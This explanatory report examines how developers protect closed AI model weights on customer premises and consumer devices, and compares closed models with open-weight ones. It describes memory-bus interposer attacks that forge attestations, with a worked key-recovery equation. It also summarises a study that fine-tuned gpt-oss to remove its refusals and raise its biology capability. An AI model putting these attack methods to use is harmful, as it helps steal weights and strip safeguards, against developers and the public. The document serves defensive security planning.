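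According to Google Cloud's guide, the models run in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the rest of the server can't read. The server has to prove continuously, through Intel's attestation service, that it is running the right software. If it loses contact with Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until contact returns.

| Step | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Cirrascale's Gemini appliance | Claude on AWS AI Factories |
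|---|---|---|---|
| Weights arrive | A Google technician installs the software | Over a private connection, or inside a replacement server | Through Amazon Bedrock |
| Server attests its software | Yes, continuously | Not described | Not described |
| Key is released | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Weights stay in protected memory | Yes, in confidential virtual machines | Yes, under confidential computing | AWS describes servers that its staff can't log in to |
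| Weights disappear without power | Not described | Yes | Not described |

The missing step is checking a machine's attestation before giving it any keys, which determines who can read the weights. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, explain that in Google's own data centers, customers of one service can have Intel do this check so that they don't have to take Google's word for it. On a customer's premises, Google needs the check so that it doesn't have to take the customer's word. Google may well use one there, but its guide to the connected version doesn't describe it.

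Dell, which makes the server, says that models stay encrypted while moving from system memory to GPU memory. Its description of its own product includes no results from anyone who tried to break this protection.

### Who can open the machine

Custody of the same model can differ considerably between products. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer is responsible for buying and maintaining the hardware for the connected version, while Google manages the software. The customer buys a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and gives Google its identification details. Because the customer maintains the server, its technician may have a good reason to open the case, such as replacing a faulty memory module.

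Google also sells an air-gapped version. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported its general release in August 2025, with confidential computing on the main processors and the NVIDIA GPUs. Early customers included three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI. Lagonsin's *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (2026) reported that by October 2026 air-gapped customers could run Gemini 3.5 Flash. Public descriptions of how this version handles keys and attestation appear to be less detailed than those of the connected version, although the air-gapped case is harder.

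Cirrascale began offering Gemini on a single eight-GPU server in April 2026, with or without a network connection. Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware. Driggers told VentureBeat that the whole model is on the machine but only in volatile memory, so it is lost when the power goes off. If someone breaks the rules of confidential computing, the machine shuts down, records a marker and must be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) repeats the company's conclusion that the model therefore "cannot be stolen".

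That conclusion goes further than the mechanism supports. Losing the model at power-off protects it from someone who steals the server or removes its disks, but not from someone who observes the machine while it runs, unless its sensors detect the intrusion. Driggers sells the appliance, and Cirrascale hasn't published a test of what those sensors detect.

If an air-gapped bank's server keeps the decrypted model only in memory, a power cut erases it. The server can reload the model from an encrypted copy on its disks, but it needs a source for the key. Without such a copy, the bank has no model until someone reconnects the server or brings a new one. Driggers described reconnecting or replacing the server as ways to install new versions, but not how a disconnected server recovers from an ordinary power failure.

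AWS AI Factories leave less to the customer, who supplies only space and power. According to AWS, only its own personnel may operate the machines, though it can agree to use local staff with a particular nationality or security clearance. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) names the Turkish bank Akbank and the oil company Petrobras among the organizations interested in running Claude this way.

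AWS's latest Nitro system, Nitro v7, extends what the company calls "Zero Operator Access" to NVIDIA's GPUs and AWS's own Trainium chips. AWS says its staff have no way to log in to Nitro servers or read the memory of the programs on them. This should protect both the weights and the customer's data from a dishonest AWS administrator. But the promise covers only AWS's operators, and the person with the best opportunity to tamper with an AI Factory may be a guard or electrician who works for the customer.

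Amazon says it meets "the security requirements set by Anthropic", which suggests that Anthropic's approval depended on more than a contract. Outsiders would need to see those requirements to know whether they cover locked cages, tamper seals and cameras, or mainly software. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, while Claude Fable is available only in a limited number of regions.

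OpenAI's models are also on Bedrock, but they aren't automatically available in every AI Factory. AWS says it works with the developers of closed models to validate each one and make it available there. A customer who wants a particular OpenAI model on its premises should therefore ask whether OpenAI has approved that model for that site.

In 2025, OpenAI installed its o3 reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use on a classified network by US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to press accounts, OpenAI's representatives carried the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. Even a 1 TB model fits on one small drive, so carrying the weights by hand is a reasonable way to get them to a computer that has no internet connection.

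A briefcase protects the weights only during transport. At Los Alamos, OpenAI depends heavily on the laboratory's guards, its background checks and the law on classified systems. These protections are much stronger than a bank's, but the customer controls all of them. If the US government decided to study the weights or keep using them, OpenAI's remaining protection would be its agreement with the government.

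| Deployment | Who owns or supplies the hardware | Who operates it | Who can physically reach it | How quickly can the developer cut off the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected | The customer | Google runs the software | The customer | After about 30 minutes without contact |
| Cirrascale's appliance, air-gapped | Cirrascale or the customer | Cirrascale, with the customer's administrators | The customer, or Cirrascale in its own data center | When someone reconnects or collects it |
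| Claude on AWS AI Factories | AWS | AWS | AWS, and whoever controls the building | Probably quickly, through AWS |
| o3 on Venado | The US government | The laboratory | The laboratory | Only with the government's cooperation |

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a "bare-metal" option in which an AI developer operates dedicated machines on someone else's premises and verifies them itself. The owner of the infrastructure is outside the trusted part of the system. This gives the developer more control than a service run by the customer, but the developer has to run a small data center operation for each site.

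### What an air gap improves and what it removes

Disconnecting a server from the internet stops most remote attackers. A criminal group abroad can't log in, and malware that gets inside can't send out the weights or the customer's confidential prompts over the internet. If a developer is mainly worried about foreign hackers, its weights may be safer at a well-guarded, disconnected site than in its own offices.

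It helps much less against people inside the building. An employee who obtains a decrypted 1 TB model can copy it in about 17 minutes to a drive that writes 1 GB per second, then carry the drive out in a pocket. The limits on outgoing data that protect weights in a cloud don't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the site has to control drives and search people.

The developer also loses four things.

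The developer can no longer check the server's attestation remotely. The server can still attest to a key server in the same building, but the customer controls the building. The developer could put the key in a tamper-resistant device there, or send an employee with the key each time the server restarts. Each visit also lets the developer inspect the machine, but a customer such as a hospital can't wait two days for an employee to arrive after a power cut.

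On a customer's premises, a developer can revoke access to a model only slowly or with the customer's cooperation. The developer can issue keys that expire, but the server then needs a clock that the customer can't turn back. If keys last 90 days and the developer discovers a problem at a random moment, the customer can keep running the model for another 45 days on average. 葉 reports that under Google's plan for Google Cloud Dedicated, a local operator can keep the system running for up to 12 months without any connection to Google, and can block updates in extreme cases. European customers want this because it stops a foreign company or government from switching off their systems. It also means that Google might be unable to revoke a copy of Gemini there for up to a year.

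Updates arrive late for the same reason. VentureBeat's interview describes the strictest option, in which Cirrascale unplugs the old server, erases it and delivers another with the new model. Replacing a server is slow, so a customer may put it off. Until the server is replaced, any security flaw in the old software stays unpatched, and the customer, who has the machine, could exploit it.

The developer can't see how people use the model or close the account of someone who misuses it. An air-gapped server can run filters and keep records, but the customer's administrators would be the first to read those records, and they may be the people misusing the model. A network connection doesn't always solve this. Amazon says that developers have no access to customers' content in an AI Factory, so Anthropic shouldn't expect to read prompts there even though the site is linked to AWS.

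The lack of oversight also makes imitation easier. Cirrascale charges a flat price for unlimited use of a server. At 10,000 tokens a second, one server would produce about 315 billion tokens in a year, enough to train a surrogate model without anyone outside the building noticing. A contract can forbid this, and the loading program can limit how much the server produces, but a limit low enough to stop imitation would also restrict a bank with thousands of honest users.

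### Attacks on the memory bus

All of these products depend on TEEs that are strongest against software attacks, but the customer has physical access to the hardware. In 2025, several teams showed that someone with this access can record or alter the data passing between a server's memory and its processor by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between them.

The data is encrypted, but to keep encryption fast enough for large memories, the same value at the same address always produces the same scrambled value. If the number 5 at one address becomes "K7" today, it will become "K7" there tomorrow. An attacker who sees "K7" at that address again knows that the number has returned, even without the encryption key. By watching many repeats during a known calculation, the attacker can work out the secrets used in it.

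The most valuable secret is the key that signs attestations. In the signature scheme that Intel's attestation uses, each signature s depends on the secret signing key d, a fingerprint of the message h, a secret random number k, and a public number r derived from k:

s = (h + r·d) / k

Someone who learns k from the memory traffic can rearrange this to find the signing key:

d = (s·k − h) / r

For example, if h = 4, r = 2 and s = 2, and the attacker learns that k = 5, then d = (10 − 4) / 2 = 3. Real signatures use enormous numbers and remainders after division, but the attacker rearranges the equation in the same way. With d, the signing key, the attacker can produce a valid attestation for a computer with no protection at all. The key server then sends that computer the model's key.

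The equipment is cheap. A team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built an interposer called Battering RAM for about $50, and it worked against Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory. A second attack, WireTap, extracted an Intel attestation key from similar machines with equipment costing under $1,000. In October, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which did the same on servers with newer DDR5 memory, also for under $1,000. It affected Intel's and AMD's current TEEs for whole virtual machines, and the team also used forged attestations to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection.

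These results are directly relevant to the connected version of Gemini, because Google's certified server has Intel processors and DDR5 memory, and its attestation relies on Intel's service. None of the teams attacked that product, and Google may have added other defenses. But the customer who maintains the server has the access that the published attacks need.

Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not designed to stop physical attacks on memory, and neither planned a fix. NVIDIA pointed to physical security as a way to reduce the risk. Relying on physical security is reasonable in a cloud provider's data center, where an attacker would first have to get past the guards. It is not reasonable on a customer's premises, because the customer is the potential attacker and employs the guards.

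An interposer on the server's main memory can't directly read the GPU's memory, which is in the same sealed package as the GPU's processor. The attacker has to intercept the weights or their key as they pass through the main processor, or use a forged attestation. The stricter design, in which only the GPU receives the key, would prevent the interception but not necessarily the use of a forged attestation, because the key server would still have to be sure that the GPU's attestation comes from the machine that will receive the weights.

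A developer can make forgery harder by releasing keys only to machines on a list. Google already collects identification details for every server that will run the connected version. If its key server checks them against the attestation, an attacker can't use a signing key extracted from a server bought elsewhere and has to extract one from a listed machine. That machine could have sensors that respond when someone opens it, as Cirrascale says its appliance does, but an interposer may be able to intercept data without changing anything the processor measures.

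Better memory encryption would address the cause. If the processor added a fresh number to each encryption, the same value would have a different encrypted form every time. The processor would have to store and check those numbers, which takes memory and time, and customers would have to buy new chips. In the meantime, the developer can seal the case, photograph the inside during inspections, and use its own technicians for every repair. AWS's arrangement helps here because a customer's employees have no ordinary reason to touch the machines.

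The cost of an attack alone won't deter a capable customer. If three engineers at $145,000 a year needed six months to adapt a published attack, their salaries would total about $218,000, roughly 0.3% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. A bank that did this would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its license and reputation to obtain a model it can already use. An intelligence service that gained access to the bank's building would risk less than the bank and gain more.

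Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's two highest security levels call for TEEs that protect against physical attack. Chipmakers themselves say ordinary servers don't provide this protection. Confidential computing on a customer's premises therefore defends well against curious administrators, stolen disks and hackers who take over the operating system. But if the customer has a laboratory and a reason to steal the model, the developer is relying mainly on locks, inspections and the customer's honesty.

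### Using an open-weight model instead

A customer can avoid the problem by running a model whose weights are already public. In June 2026, the data analysis company Palantir began offering US agencies NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in air-gapped systems. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

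Nobody has to hide an open model from the building's owner. The server can restart after a power cut without requesting a key, and the agency can examine the weights, change them and keep using them if the supplier goes out of business. European governments worry about depending on a foreign company, and an open model avoids that dependence. Disconnecting the server doesn't reduce the developer's control, because the developer never had the power to revoke the model or watch for misuse.

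The weights need to be kept secret again once the agency trains the model on its own files. The new weights may reveal something about those files, and an enemy who copied the weights could study how the agency's system behaves. But the agency now owns the weights, the keys and the building, so it has no reason to attack its own memory bus. It still has to keep out thieves and dishonest employees, which ordinary encryption, locked rooms and access rules are designed to do.

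A customer that chooses an open model instead usually gives up some ability. Cirrascale, which earns money from hosting the best models, describes the choice as one between those and "less capable ones" that a customer can control. A bank can test this on its own work, because Google's air-gapped platform now supports the open Gemma and Mistral models alongside Gemini. The bank can give the same thousand documents to each model and count the errors. If an open model does the job nearly as well, the bank gains little from the closed one, and the closed model's developer has taken on the risk of another copy of its weights for a small improvement.

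## Deciding which models to ship

A developer that puts a model on a server at a bank can seal the server, inspect it and sue the bank if the weights leak, but it can't do this with the owners of several million phones. Anyone deciding whether to ship a model to consumers therefore has to ask whether that amounts to publishing its weights. The argument that it does has three premises: many people hold the file, one of them can share a working copy with everyone else, and nobody can recall a copy once it has spread.

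### Is shipping a model the same as publishing it?

For popular products, many people hold the file. Google (2026) reported in April that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices. If one owner in ten million had the skill and desire to extract it, that would be 14 people. The assumption that many people hold the file is weaker for a machine that sells a few hundred units to customers the developer knows by name.

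Only one of those 14 people has to succeed for the weights to become public. Every device of a given type normally holds the same decrypted weights, so one upload is enough, as with the copy of Gemini Nano that someone took from Chrome. But a successful thief may not upload anything, since a competitor would want to keep its advantage and a spy agency would want to hide its method.

Hardly anyone disputes that a shared copy of a model's weights can't be recalled. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues for publishing weights, but concedes that the developer can't control them afterward. Deleting a leaked file from a website makes it harder to find, but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

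Even so, shipping differs somewhat from publishing, because licenses deter companies from using stolen weights. Few would build a product on them when they could legally use Gemma 4. Licenses don't deter criminals or anonymous hobbyists, so they reduce the developer's commercial loss much more than they reduce the danger to the public.

Hardware protection might also last for as long as secrecy matters. If open-weight models will match a model in four months, a TEE that holds for six months is good enough, but nobody knows in advance how long it will hold. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone extracts and shares the weights, the chance is 19% over four months and 46% over a year. A company might accept a 19% risk of losing a commercial lead early, but not a 19% risk of giving everyone help with biological weapons. The monthly chance can also jump, as it did for NeuralHash when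 Apple's announcement made people curious about it. Most app developers can't run their models in a phone's TEE anyway.

Finally, a hidden copy is harder to use than a public download, which comes with instructions, a license and support in common software. Weights stored in a private format inside a phone are useful to almost nobody until someone extracts them. This delay helps, but the developer can't choose when it ends, and it protects least against skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be the most dangerous.

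The argument is therefore a sound basis for planning around safety risks, but it overstates the commercial risk. A developer should ship only models whose weights could safely be made public, but it can expect licenses and the effort of extracting the weights to deter many commercial thieves.

### A procedure

A developer can turn this into five steps:

1. Assume that someone will extract the weights and publish them.
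2. Train a copy further, as an attacker would, and measure the dangerous things it can do.
3. Compare the results with those of the best open-weight model.
4. Estimate how much money the company would lose if the weights leaked.
5. Decide whether to ship the model, shrink it, split it or keep it in the cloud.

OpenAI took the second and third steps before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained it on expert biology data and taught it to use a web browser better.

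One of their tests shows why the further training matters. The normal model scored zero on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. But the retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The researchers also compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. At that level, a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model.

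Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Giving the rival models the same training would make the comparison fairer, but the developer would also have to pay for an attack on someone else's model.

A developer that asks only how much its own model adds can also miss the combined effect of many small releases. If ten developers in turn each release a model 3 points better than the last, each can call its own step small, but together they have added 30 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit that it won't cross, whatever others have released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both kinds of test. OpenAI asked whether the release would "significantly advance" the biological abilities of open models. It also asked whether an attacker could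 bring gpt-oss up to the High level, and concluded that they couldn't.

The commercial loss from a stolen model depends on what customers could use instead. The newsletter Interconnects describes very large cost reductions once a freely licensed open model can do a task. After that, stealing a model to do the same task saves a thief little. The loss is greatest while the model does something that customers will pay for and no open model can do.

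A developer can shrink a model by using fewer weights or by removing dangerous material from its training data, but neither guarantees safety. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such cut. A developer that shrinks a model has to repeat the attack on the smaller version before shipping it.

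### How far behind open models are

The third step requires up-to-date information about open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best closed model available to the public on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

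The gap changes even when nobody releases a model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and it fell a day further behind each day after that. A new open model can then close much of the gap at once. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses a related index, puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest at 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out a month after V3.

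How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, found a longer gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some open models may have trained on the public questions or similar ones, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. A developer that relies on public scores could wrongly conclude that its own model adds nothing new.

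These figures compare the largest models on both sides. A closed model small enough for a phone will almost always be weaker overall than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its general score is little help in deciding whether it is safe to ship. The developer has to compare the particular abilities that could cause harm. Open models already have some of these. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A phone model that could do the same would add little to what attackers can already do, but one that could attack systems GLM-5.3 can't would add more.

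### A model that a public one has surpassed

Suppose a company has trained a model with 4 billion weights to draft messages in its phone app. It removes the refusals from a copy, trains the copy further and finds that the copy does worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro on every dangerous task. The copy also does no better than Gemma 4 E4B, which an attacker could use if they needed a model that fits on a phone. A leak would therefore add little danger, and the company can make the rest of the decision on financial grounds.

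The company spent $2 million on the model, but a rival could get similar quality by spending $500,000 on adapting Gemma 4. Stealing the model would therefore save the rival at most $500,000. If the company would lose about $500,000 in sales, and estimates a 20% chance that a rival uses a stolen copy, its expected loss is $100,000. If running the model on servers instead would cost $360,000 a year, the company should ship the model.

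The expected loss also limits what the company should spend on protection. Encrypting the file with a key from the phone's hardware may take an engineer a few weeks and is probably worth it, but negotiating with every phone maker for access to TrustZone isn't. If a better open model comes out, the expected loss falls further, and the company may decide to build on that model and stop maintaining its own.

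### A model with an ability no public model has

Suppose a company has trained a model of the same size on its own unpublished laboratory results, to help technicians work out why experiments fail. The model is far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability. But after an attacker trains it further, it scores 70% on a test of dangerous biology, while the best open-weight model scores 45% after the same training. Judged by general ability alone, the model would seem safe to ship, but anyone with a copy would gain help they couldn't get elsewhere.

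The company tries shrinking the model by retraining it without the most sensitive results. The score falls to 60%, which is still 15 points above the best public model. The smaller version shouldn't go on phones either, unless the company has good evidence that those 15 points make no difference to what an attacker could do.

The company can instead split the work by running an ordinary open model on the phone for everyday questions and the full model in the cloud for difficult ones. Technicians without a connection won't get the best answers, but the company keeps the full model's weights off phones and can check who its customers are.

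Waiting for open models to catch up may not help. Open models usually lag by only a few months because companies train similar models on similar data. This model's lead comes from results that nobody else has, so open models could take years to match it, or could match it next week if another laboratory publishes its data. The company should repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model comes out. It also needs a margin for error, because an attacker may find a better training method than its own testers did.

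### What developers ship

Google's latest phone model, Gemini Nano 4, is close to the first case because it is built on the open Gemma 4. Speed tests by litert-community show that the smaller Gemma 4 model also runs on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Raspberry Pi. Someone who wants a model like Gemini Nano 4 can use Gemma 4 instead of breaking into an Android phone.

In June, Microsoft announced different plans for the weights of two new models. According to Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026), it planned to put Aion 1.0 Instruct, which handles tasks such as summarizing text, on users' computers and also publish its weights in July. Aion 1.0 Plan, a model with 14 billion weights that can use other software, comes with Windows on capable computers, but Microsoft announced no public release of its weights. By the argument above, Microsoft should have tested Plan as if it were going to publish the weights.

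Apple puts two of its five newest models on its devices and runs the other three on servers. Its announcement doesn't offer the on-device weights for download. Apple's most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud.

None of these companies puts its largest closed model on consumer devices, but that isn't good evidence that they fear theft. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, about 20 times the memory of the best-equipped phones. Even small models strain a phone. Android Authority gives the sizes of the two Gemma 4 models as 4.2 and 5.9 GB, which suit phones with at least 12 GB of memory. *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026) reported that only seven phones had Gemini Nano 4. *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) attributes the small number to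 the phones' hardware. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* also promotes the new model's lower battery use.

Apple likewise keeps its 20-billion-weight model in flash storage to save memory. Microsoft (2026) says the hardware requirements of its earlier model for Edge limited how many devices could run it. In these announcements, the companies give memory, speed and battery life as reasons, not the risk of theft.

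More powerful personal computers will make it clearer why closed developers keep their best models off them. Microsoft's announcement included a desktop computer for developers with 128 GB of memory, enough for a model with about 200 billion weights at 4 bits each, and a larger machine, due by the end of 2026, for models with up to a trillion weights. If closed developers still keep their best models off such computers, lack of memory won't explain it. Servers on customers' premises already have enough memory, and Google protects Gemini on them with confidential computing, which suggests that theft matters to closed developers.

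### Rules that depend on the difference

Some rules treat published weights differently from secret ones. The clearest example is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the research center CSET describes as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the act's rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

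The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code commits companies to protecting their weights against theft. It exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can download. The duty also ends when the weights become publicly available for download or the company securely deletes them.

The exemption fits the message-drafting model well, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download for free. It fits the laboratory model less easily, because that model is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. The commitment doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A company could cite a general capability index and claim the exemption, but the chapter also states that it should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which counts against that reading.

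A model can also qualify for the exemption suddenly. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, a developer could argue that any closed model with fewer than 337 points on Raschka's index was exempt, even if it had needed protection the day before. The exemption covers only models weaker than one that is already public, so developers can't use it to advance open models in a series of small steps, as they could under OpenAI's question about "significantly" advancing them.

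A company must still protect a closed model's weights after putting the model on phones, because the public still can't openly download them. Under the chapter, companies should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, which would be strange for a model on 140 million phones. A company may use other measures that achieve the same objective, but it would have to explain how it accounts for copies that belong to its customers.

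Few AI models that run on phones will raise this problem soon, because the chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 4 billion weights would have to be trained on about 417 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. A model with 200 billion weights, which would fit on Microsoft's 128 GB computer, would need only 8.3 trillion. The threshold could therefore start to matter as larger models move onto personal computers.

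For the models it covers, the chapter also supports the second step of the procedure. Companies have to test a model with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it would have, including by training it further.

The US export rule that the Commerce Department abandoned in 2025 drew a similar line by covering only closed weights. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 proposal, would replace the choice between open and closed with several tiers of release based on a risk assessment. A closed model on consumer devices would fit between a cloud service and a public download.

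The developers' own frameworks are less specific. Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published a separate test for closed weights on customers' devices, but their general standards still limit what they can ship there. Google's 2025 recommendations started at RAND's SL2, a security level that should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Amateurs were able to get the Gemini Nano file from Chrome in 2024, so a model that needed SL2 could not have shipped that way.

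OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss could fill much of this gap. They would work unchanged for a closed model on a phone because they assume that the attacker has the weights.
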